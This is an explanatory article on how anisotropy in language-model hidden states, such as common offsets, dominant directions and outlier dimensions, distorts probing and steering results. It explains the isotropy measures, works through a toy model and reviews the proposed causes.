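# How representation anisotropy confounds probing and steering results in language models

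## Hidden states, linear probes and steering vectors

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to find out what information they contain. They also steer the model by adding vectors to its hidden states to change what it writes. Both methods work with directions in the space of hidden states, but hidden states are spread unevenly through that space. They are centered away from the origin, they vary far more in some directions than in others, and a few of their coordinates often take extreme values. These properties are together called anisotropy. Because of anisotropy, a probe's score, the cosine between two vectors, or the effect of a steering vector can reflect the overall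 distribution of hidden states instead of the concept being studied.

The distortions can be large. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) compared the centres of clusters of hidden states in Pythia-160m, a small open model, and found an average cosine of 0.362. Subtracting the mean reduced this to 0.002. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derived several probe directions from the same hidden states of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction accounted for how widely hidden states vary among texts of the same class, and it ranked a text with the concept above a text without it 96–98% of the time. A direction that ignored this variation did so 60–89% of the time. Steering effects deserve similar suspicion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at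 two steering strengths. The concept vector shifted it 18 to 34 points more than the random one, so the finding holds, but confirming this required the random vector as a control.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, and then sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, so the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ is a running total:

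h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + feed-forward output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + feed-forward output of layer ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The equation leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the input to each block.

The residual stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its additive structure gives no single coordinate a special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This makes it more surprising that trained models develop individual coordinates with extreme values.

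A text has one hidden state per token per layer, so every experiment requires choosing which ones to use. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token's hidden state at a layer just under halfway through the model. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in Google's Gemma models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) score every token and then combine the scores.

The usual reason for expecting a concept to correspond to a direction is the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that projecting a hidden state onto the right direction approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, and that adding or subtracting that direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and has well-documented counterexamples. The weak version covers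 only some concepts, and much of its support comes from successful probing and steering, so anything that distorts those experiments also affects the evidence for it.

### Describing a cloud of hidden states

Running a few thousand texts through a model and keeping one hidden state from each gives a cloud of points in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of coordinates in each hidden state. A few standard quantities describe this cloud.

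The mean μ is the average of all the hidden states, coordinate by coordinate. It marks the centre of the cloud.

The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Covariance extends the idea to two coordinates: multiply their deviations from their means and average the products. A positive covariance means that the two tend to be high together. The covariance matrix collects all of these numbers:

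Σ = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate. The variance of the cloud along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. When the texts fall into two classes, with and without a concept, researchers often subtract each class's mean before pooling the data. This gives the within-class covariance, Σ_W, which describes the variation left over once the label is fixed. Its scale depends heavily on the model. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a variance of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing which model it came from.

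The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud varies most. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The directions with the most variance sometimes carry far less information than the rest. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined layers of multilingual models in which two principal components carried 98% of the variance. Probes for distinguishing ten languages scored at chance on those two components and 96–99% on the remaining ones.

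Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. Treating a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 as strong evidence of a relationship assumes that the vectors are scattered evenly around the origin. In that case, two vectors picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles.

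AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two classes. Suppose each hidden state gets the score w · h for some direction w. Then

AUROC = probability that w · h₊ is greater than w · h₋

where h₊ comes from a random text with the concept and h₋ from a random text without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nothing.

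### Fitting a linear probe

The recipe has changed little since Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed it. One collects texts with labels, for instance positive and negative reviews, runs them through the model without altering its weights, and stores the hidden states from one layer. A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weight vector w has one entry per coordinate, b is an intercept, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the training texts. The loss is −log p for a text with the concept and −log(1 − p) for a text without it. Some researchers drop the intercept, as Wu and colleagues do in their formula.

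Researchers often train a probe on fewer labelled texts than the hidden state has coordinates. Wu and colleagues, for example, train on 144 examples per concept. With so many weights to adjust, a probe can usually separate its training texts perfectly even when the labels are meaningless. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights and test the probe on texts left out of training.

If a probe scores well, the usual conclusion is that the information is readable, meaning that a weighted sum of coordinates is enough to recover the label. Belinkov notes that the literature also refers to the "quality" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the terms, and that a score is hard to interpret in isolation. Whether a score of 87.8 is high depends on what a probe achieves on a version of the model with random weights, or on a control task in which the experimenter has shuffled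 the labels. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may have no effect on later layers. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

### Mean differences and steering vectors

A simpler way to get a direction needs no training at all. Average the hidden states of the texts with the concept, average those of the texts without it, and subtract:

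Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This mean difference can serve as a probe, with h · Δμ as the score. The score does not account for how widely each class spreads, which is why Sadeghi and Becker's weaker direction lost accuracy. The Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, corrects for this spread by maximising the variance between classes relative to the variance within them. With fewer texts than coordinates, Σ_W has no inverse, so in practice practitioners add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it before inverting.

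More often the mean difference serves as a steering vector. While the model generates text, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer, usually at every generated token, according to

h → h + c·v

where v is the steering vector and c sets the strength. All later layers then compute with the altered state. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that the best-known methods differ mainly in where v comes from. They start from contrastive pairs, such as the same multiple-choice question ending once in the answer that exhibits a behaviour and once in the answer that does not. Contrastive activation addition averages the differences within the pairs, which gives the mean difference again. Representation engineering takes the first principal component of those differences, and inference-time intervention takes the weights of a trained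 classifier.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the single vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊. This follows because an average minimises squared error. The theorem is about distances between hidden states, so one still has to test whether behaviour follows the hidden states.

The strength of a steering vector is harder to standardise than its direction. Wu and colleagues scale v to length 1, multiply it by the largest activation they observed for the concept, and then try 14 further factors. They choose the best factor on half of their test instructions and report results on the other half. Sadeghi and Becker make the length of the added vector proportional to the length of each hidden state. They then compare directions at strengths that have the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on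 unrelated text. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

A probe can show at most that information is present in a hidden state. In a steering experiment, researchers change the hidden state and observe the effect, so they take success as evidence that the steering direction influences behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept this interpretation but add that one vector may alter several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through an unintended mechanism. The best direction for detecting a concept also need not be the best one for steering it.

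An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows why steering results need a control. They asked three models trivia questions and steered them towards "unknown". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, against 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect, so the vector had a real effect on abstention. Steering also turned some wrong answers into right ones, in 11, 3 and 3% of the cases where a right answer had appeared among the model's other attempts, but the random direction did so in 6, 6 and 9%. Without this control, the corrections might have been mistaken for the retrieval of hidden knowledge. The results give no evidence that the corrections had to do with the concept, though the groups were small, with between 33 and 71 questions.

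### Confounds

A confound is a factor other than the one under study that affects the measurement, so the researcher may credit its effect to the wrong cause. Many confounds in probing come from the choice of texts. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may actually detect frequency. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrated the problem by probing for a concept that the representations did not contain. Probe accuracy was about 50%, as it should be, when the concept was uncorrelated with a second feature that the representations did contain, but it rose as the experimenters strengthened the correlation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of the same weakness in steering vectors, since a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting texts may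 pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept.

Anisotropy is a confound in the geometry of the hidden states. Carefully matching texts can keep topic or length from differing between the classes, but it does not center the hidden states at the origin or equalize their variance across directions. A large shared component can make unrelated vectors look similar, and a direction with very high variance can hide a real difference.

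### A toy model with 100 coordinates

A small artificial example lets us follow these effects by hand. In it, every hidden state has 100 independent coordinates, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution within a class, and half of the texts contain the concept.

| Coordinate | Overall mean | Standard deviation within each class | Mean with the concept minus mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|
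| 1 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Texts with the concept therefore average 52 on coordinate 1, and texts without it average 48. On coordinate 2, the averages are 1 and −1. The other 98 coordinates are unrelated to the concept.

Coordinate 1 has a mean of 50, which gives all hidden states a common offset, and its standard deviation makes it both a dominant direction and an outlier dimension. Real models come close to having such a dominant offset. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) took 169 vectors for demographic groups from the last-token hidden states of a language model and divided the length of their mean by their average length. The ratio was 0.950, on a scale where vectors pointing in random directions would give a value near 0 and vectors all pointing the same way would give 1.

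The toy model is unrealistic in other ways. In real models, coordinates correlate with one another, and dominant directions rarely line up with a single axis. The toy model also has no later layers, so it can show how a steering vector changes a hidden state, but drawing conclusions about behaviour requires assuming which coordinates the rest of the network responds to.

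## What anisotropy is and how it is measured

Researchers use the word "anisotropy" for several properties of hidden states, and a model can have one without the others. The strictest definition concerns only variance. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman et al., 2021) calls a cloud of points isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, which means the cloud varies equally in every direction, wherever its centre lies. Other definitions depend on the centre. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) describes anisotropic hidden states as concentrated in a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity even between unrelated texts. Any cloud far enough from the origin fits this description, even if it varies equally in every direction around its mean.

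### Offset, dominant directions and outlier dimensions

The common offset is the nonzero mean μ of the hidden states at a layer. Dominant directions are the few principal components that carry most of the variance. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values or variance are far larger than those of the others. Each can occur alone, as three artificial point clouds show.

An example of the offset starts with points that have 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding 5 to every coordinate moves the centre 50 units from the origin and gives two random points an average cosine of about 0.96. The variance is still the same in all directions, and no coordinate has a larger mean than the others.

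We can create a dominant direction by starting again from the even cloud around the origin. For each point, we draw one random number with standard deviation 1 and add it to all 100 coordinates. Every coordinate then has a variance of 2, so there is still no outlier dimension. But the coordinates now tend to rise and fall together, and the variance along the direction in which they all increase equally is 101, about half of the total of 200.

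A representation can have an outlier dimension without a dominant direction only if it has many dimensions. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, all with mean 0, and one has a variance of 10 while the others have a variance of 1. That coordinate is an outlier dimension, but it carries only 0.24% of the total variance.

In trained models, these properties often overlap. Rudman and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2 and found that the coordinates of the mean hidden state ranged from −32 to 198. A few extreme coordinates can therefore account for much of the offset.

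### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension takes extreme values for a large share of tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value in one dimension of one token, and very few tokens have one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its activations exceeded 6 in magnitude in more than 25% of layers and for more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, none of which held massive activations.

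Extreme values at a few tokens and outlier dimensions also tend to appear at different depths. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the extreme values emerge in early layers, persist through the middle of the model and fade towards the end. They occur in fixed coordinates, at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop or an underscore. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions are most common in the last layer. In Pythia-12b, most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list compiled at one layer may be wrong for another.

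When a model has a massive activation, the measurement can depend heavily on which tokens are used. Suppose a coordinate equals 10,000 at the first token of every text and 0 everywhere else. If only the last token of each text is kept, the coordinate is always 0. If all the tokens of 100-token texts are pooled, it has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 995. Averaging over the tokens of each text gives 100 for a 100-token text and 200 for a 50-token text, so the averaged coordinate encodes text length.

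### Mean cosine between random pairs

The oldest measure in common use is the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states:

mean cosine = average of cos(h, h′) over random pairs h, h′

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced anisotropy as a baseline for measuring how much a word's hidden state changes with its context. Ethayarajh measured this change by the cosine between occurrences of the same word. A cosine of 0.95 suggests little change if unrelated words average 0, but a great deal if they average 0.99. He therefore subtracted the mean cosine between random words. In GPT-2, this mean was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. He concluded that the hidden states occupy a narrow cone.

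A short calculation shows what the number captures. Scale each hidden state to length 1 and call the result e. The cosine of a pair is then e · e′, and for independently drawn pairs its average is the squared length of the average e. If all hidden states have similar lengths, this gives

mean cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + total variance)

Mean cosine therefore compares the size of the offset with the total amount of spread. It hardly depends on whether that spread is even.

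In the toy model from the previous section, coordinate 1 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the mean cosine is about 0.96. If we reduce that standard deviation to 1, to match the other coordinates, the hidden states vary equally in every direction around their mean, but the mean cosine stays at about 0.96. The large variance had little effect on the cosine because it was parallel to the mean offset, so it changed the lengths of the hidden states much more than their directions.

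When data are centred, mean cosine can also miss anisotropy caused by uneven variance. Rudman and colleagues showed this with two-dimensional clouds of points around the origin, in which one coordinate had a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 1, 3 or 75. The last cloud is almost a line, yet all three were perfectly isotropic according to mean cosine. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the same problem in training. They fine-tuned models with a penalty on high cosines, which earlier researchers had proposed to make hidden states more isotropic. The penalty changed the mean of the hidden states but not how evenly their variance was distributed.

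The spread of the cosines can reveal anisotropy even when their average is zero. After centring, cosines in the toy model average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Cosines in an even cloud of d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so 0.35 matches an even cloud of about 8 dimensions, although the toy model has 100. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation reduces the spread of the cosines to 0.10, the value for an even cloud of 100 dimensions.

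A mean cosine near 1 also does not show that the hidden states have lost information. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured a mean cosine of 0.9999 in the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that uses a recurrent state in place of attention. A probe meant to recognise grammatical sentences from these states put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh attribute this failure to the nearly constant direction of the states. But they also report that a probe on the same kind of state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy in a single run. If that result holds, near-constant direction alone cannot explain the failure on grammatical sentences.

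### Variance shares and the participation ratio

Measures of spread start from the covariance matrix Σ, which ignores the offset. The simplest are the shares of variance in the largest principal component and in the largest coordinate:

top component share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

top coordinate share = largest diagonal entry of Σ / sum of the diagonal entries

Here λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ in descending order. Rotating the cloud leaves the component share unchanged but can greatly change the coordinate share. In the diagonal example above, the top component has half of the variance, while the top coordinate has 1%. Both shares require centred data. Otherwise, the squared offset counts as variance, and the toy model's top component share rises from about 50% to 96%.

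Neither share describes the rest of the spectrum. With half of the variance in one component, the other half may lie in a single further component or in thousands. The participation ratio takes all the eigenvalues into account:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, PR is exactly k, so it works as an effective number of dimensions. The top component's share is always at least 1/PR and at most 1/√PR.

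Squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones most of the weight, so the participation ratio (PR) can be low even when the other directions carry information. In the multilingual layers that Holmström and colleagues examined, two components held 98% of the variance, which limits the PR to about 2.1, yet the other components held nearly all the information about language.

### IsoScore and IsoScore*

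Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to run from 0, when all the variance lies along one line, to 1, when it is even. The calculation rescales the list of eigenvalues to length √d and measures its distance from a list of ones:

λ̂ = √d · λ / ‖λ‖

δ = ‖λ̂ − 1‖ / √(2(d − √d))

The distance δ, which they call the isotropy defect, then gives an effective number of dimensions k and the final score:

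k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1)

The quantity k is the participation ratio. Because λ̂ has length √d, the squared distance ‖λ̂ − 1‖² equals 2d minus twice the sum of the entries of λ̂. Substituting this into the formula for k gives (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²). IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to compare models with hidden states of different sizes.

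The table shows the measures for the toy model, computed on texts from only one class to exclude variation due to the concept. Including both classes changes the numbers only slightly.

| Measure | Original | After centring | After standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Top coordinate share | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 3.9 | 100 |
| IsoScore | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

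Both IsoScore and the participation ratio come out too low when there are few texts. A sample of n hidden states varies in at most n − 1 directions, whatever the size of the space. For normally distributed data, the bias is roughly

1/PR in the sample ≈ 1/PR of the full distribution + 1/n

Rudman and Eickhoff demonstrated the problem with a 768-dimensional cloud whose true score was 0.86. By the formula above, a sample of 700 points from it would score only about 0.44. Their remedy, IsoScore*, applies the same calculation to a mixture of two covariance matrices:

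Σ_ζ = (1 − ζ) · Σ_X + ζ · Σ_S

Σ_X is estimated from the small sample and Σ_S from a much larger one. The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each contributes. With 75,000 points in the larger sample, the estimate became far more stable, even when the small sample had 700 points.

When no larger sample exists, the standard substitute is to add ζ times the identity matrix to Σ_X. This makes any set of hidden states look more isotropic, by an amount that depends on their scale. Given the variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured, adding 0.1 to every coordinate's variance would overwhelm the original variances in LLaMA-3.1-8B but have no visible effect on Gemma-3-12B.

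IsoScore* measures how unevenly variance is distributed, but does not show which coordinates hold the excess. The toy model and the diagonal example both have a participation ratio of 3.9 and a score of 0.03, but the excess variance lies in one coordinate of the toy model and is shared by all 100 in the diagonal example. As a result, standardization raises the toy model's participation ratio to 100 but leaves the diagonal example's at 3.9. IsoScore* is also unaffected by the offset. A useful description of a set of hidden states therefore needs a measure of offset, a participation ratio, and the largest coordinate share.

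### From narrow cones to uneven variance

Two years after Ethayarajh described the narrow cone, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) questioned it in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*. They identified isolated clusters in the hidden states and argued that each cluster can be isotropic even when the whole cloud is not. For example, suppose two clusters each have a variance of 1 in all 100 dimensions and their centres are 20 units apart. The combined cloud has a participation ratio of 3.9, compared with 100 for each cluster.

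Biś and colleagues, also in 2021, proposed that hidden states form a nearly even cloud that has shifted away from the origin, so that subtracting the mean restores isotropy. They measured isotropy with the partition score, which adds up exp(c · h) over all hidden states h for each of several directions c and divides the smallest total by the largest. Rudman and colleagues objected to this measure because it responded strongly to the mean in their tests, and they conclude that centred data will score close to 1 regardless of their shape. The shift is real, but a high score after centring is not evidence that the remaining cloud is even.

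Rudman and colleagues found that IsoScore stayed below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (the last two read text in both directions), which corresponds to fewer than 140 evenly used dimensions out of 768. IsoScore did not decline significantly from early to late layers, so the steep rise in mean cosine that Ethayarajh saw in GPT-2's upper layers is better read as a growing offset relative to the spread than as a collapse into fewer dimensions.

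Rudman and colleagues also reported lower mean cosines than earlier studies. They suspected sampling noise, since some of those studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. But noise can explain only a small gap, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, and so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

Better measures also weakened the assumption that anisotropy is a defect. Rudman and Eickhoff used IsoScore* as a training penalty that could make variance more or less even. Across three models and nine fine-tuning tasks, making hidden states less isotropic tended to improve performance. Uneven variance can therefore be useful to a model even though it can mislead researchers who compare directions.

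### Measurements in current models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much of the variance a single coordinate carries in open models, as part of a study of how they refuse harmful requests. One coordinate carried 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3-7B the largest share was 1.4%, so models of nearly the same size can differ widely.

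Participation ratios depended just as much on the token. The table gives values for the control token at the end of the prompt, where the decision to refuse forms, and for the text of the request. These come from 240 texts per model, or 128 for GPT-OSS-20B. The last column is for a separate set of hidden states, also from the content of texts, that Reblitz-Richardson used to compare moral concepts.

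| Model | Control token, raw | Control token, standardized | Request: last token / average over tokens | Moral-concept texts: raw → standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 / 40.4 | 43 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 / 32.7 | 1.0 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 14.2 | 97.3 / 26.7 | 1.5 → 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | not measured | not measured |

The participation ratio of 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B implies that one principal component carried more than 95% of the variance in the moral-concept texts, while the largest coordinate carried 59%. If both figures describe the same hidden states, other coordinates must have varied with the largest one. The same pattern appears in Llama-3.1-8B, where a participation ratio of 1.5 implies that the top component carried between 67% and 82% of the variance, compared with 32% for the largest coordinate. Removing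 one outlier dimension would therefore leave much of the dominant direction in place.

At the control token, the low values come instead from correlated coordinates, as in the diagonal example. In OLMo-3, the largest coordinate carried only 0.2% of the variance there, yet the participation ratio was 14.7. Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each coordinate's values independently across texts, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. In all four models, the real participation ratio was only 4 to 8% of the shuffled one. Standardization does little to change this narrowness.

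The sample size also affects these comparisons. With 240 texts, the bias formula would raise the 97.3 at Llama's last request token to roughly 160 and the 10.3 at its control token to only about 11, so the true gap between the two positions is probably wider than the table shows. Hidden states are not normally distributed, so the corrected values are only rough.

The most extreme values vary even more between models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 model versions from eight open families. The largest activation ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B-it. Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks, but the differences between families were much greater. Newer models did not consistently have higher or lower peaks. Peaks rose from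 Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply, to 956 in Qwen3.5-9B, while they rose from the second generation of Gemma to the third.

Chen and colleagues used an existing rule to decide which of these peaks count as massive activations. The value must exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median magnitude of the same token's coordinates. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one such value. Qwen2.5-1.5B had none despite a peak of 7,968, because the median at that token was 13.9 and the ratio was only about 570. The other three without one were Qwen3.5 models, whose activations were small overall.

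You can learn little from a maximum alone about how the hidden states in an experiment are distributed. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from tests for coordinates that stay abnormal across many tokens. A huge value that never changes also adds nothing to the variance. GPT-OSS-20B's maximum was 43,008 and Qwen2.5-7B's was 13,248, but their participation ratios at the control token were almost the same, 9.4 and 8.6.

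## Why trained models develop offsets and outlier dimensions

Researchers have proposed several causes of anisotropy, most of which explain only one of its forms (the common offset, the outlier dimensions, or the massive activations). They have tested some of these causes by changing the suspected factor and retraining the model, but for others they have only a correlation.

### Rare tokens and the Adam optimizer

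To predict the next token, a model compares its final hidden state h with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, the output embedding e_i. The dot product e_i · h is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities p_i. At each training step, plain gradient descent then changes the embeddings in proportion to

(1 − p_i) · h for the token that actually came next

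−p_i · h for every other token

Each update moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state h and all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push its embedding away. Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that rare and unused tokens therefore drive the representations away from the origin in a shared direction. Biś and colleagues later called this the common enemy effect.

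*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. The updates above sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so plain gradient descent can move individual embeddings a long way but can't move their mean.

Language models usually train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of its second moment, a running average of the parameter's squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for embeddings this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, Adam therefore scales its updates up by a factor of 10 relative to the other's. Suppose these two tokens are the whole vocabulary, the common one comes next, and the model had given it a probability of 0.9. Plain gradient descent would change the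 common token's embedding by 0.1h and the rare token's by −0.1h, leaving the mean unchanged. With Adam's scaling, the changes are 0.1h and −1.0h, so the mean moves.

This argument proves that the mean can move, but not that it keeps moving in the same direction. Evidence that it does comes from Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, who trained pairs of models, one with Adam and one with Coupled Adam, a variant that uses the same averaged second moment for every embedding. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean embedding was 82% of the average embedding length with Adam and 3% with Coupled Adam. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, it was 41% with Adam and 14% with Coupled Adam, and the test loss was almost unchanged (2.131 and 2.129). With a quarter of the training data, Coupled Adam made the larger model slightly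 worse. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the remaining shift comes from weight tying, the common practice of using the same vectors as input and output embeddings.

This offset does not help the model predict tokens. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the mean logit equals the mean embedding times h. Subtracting the mean embedding therefore lowers every logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The offset can do harm, because large logits make rounding errors worse. In models with 16 to 221 million parameters, subtracting the mean embedding after every training step made training much less likely to diverge at high learning rates.

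These experiments are about embeddings, but most probes use hidden states from the middle of the model. With weight tying, the shifted embeddings are also the starting point of the residual stream, so the shift can reach the middle layers directly. Without weight tying, a shift in the output embeddings has no such route, so an offset in those layers needs another explanation.

### Is anisotropy inherent to self-attention?

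In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for anisotropy in models where rare tokens were an unlikely cause. Language models that read characters or bytes all had a clearly raised mean cosine between random hidden states in at least one layer, and the ones that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have the highest values. Speech transformers had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers had high values in at least one layer, but MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had low values throughout. Most of the convolution-based vision networks also had low values.

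Godey and colleagues looked for a mechanism in attention itself. For each token, an attention head computes a query, takes its dot product with the key of every token it can attend to, and applies a softmax to get each token's weight. When they added a constant vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, attention became sharper as the vector grew, with more of the weight going to a few tokens. The outputs also had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs, whatever the size of the added vector.

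Similarly, across checkpoints saved during a BERT model's training, the mean query and mean key drifted along a shared axis, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. Attention sharpened over the same period. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps produce it.

An offset in the keys alone could not have this effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. An offset in the queries does matter, because it makes a head favour the same keys whatever the current token is. The proposal is therefore plausible, but the evidence from training is a correlation in a single run.

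Machina and Mercer took the opposite position in their 2024 paper, *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that Machina and Mercer found large Pythia models to be more isotropic than comparable models and attributed this to the absence of weight tying.

The two papers' findings are mostly compatible, although their titles contradict each other. If "inherent" means that every transformer must be anisotropic, then Pythia and the MiT model that Godey and colleagues tested are counterexamples. If it means that self-attention tends to create an offset, which training choices can strengthen or weaken, both sets of results fit. Neither comparison isolates weight tying or self-attention as the cause, since the models also differ in other ways. Isolating the cause would require training the same model with and without the suspected feature, as Stollenwerk and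 Stollenwerk did for Adam.

### Token frequency

Token frequency also seems to contribute to outlier dimensions. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied two outlier dimensions in BERT-base. The size of a token's coordinate in these dimensions correlated with how often the token had appeared in the training data, much more strongly than in randomly chosen dimensions. The correlation peaked in the middle layers for one dimension and in the early layers for the other.

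Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes outlier dimensions by training three smaller BERT models on different versions of the data. In the baseline, a separator token followed every sentence. In the second version, the separator appeared only once every 256 tokens, making it about ten times rarer. In the third, they replaced many frequent words with rare ones. They then switched off each model's outlier dimensions one at a time and measured its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

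| Training data | Full model | Most damaging outlier dimension off |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many frequent words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the frequency account, since flattening the distribution almost removed the model's dependence on its outliers. But this model was also worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference. The middle row does not fit a simple version of the account, because making the most frequent special token rarer increased the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

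Puccetti and colleagues found outlier dimensions that disrupt the model in a vision transformer, but not in a protein model or the speech model Wav2Vec. They attribute the absence to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 items. Godey and colleagues measured a raised mean cosine similarity in speech models including Wav2Vec, so a model can have that form of anisotropy without outlier dimensions that disrupt it.

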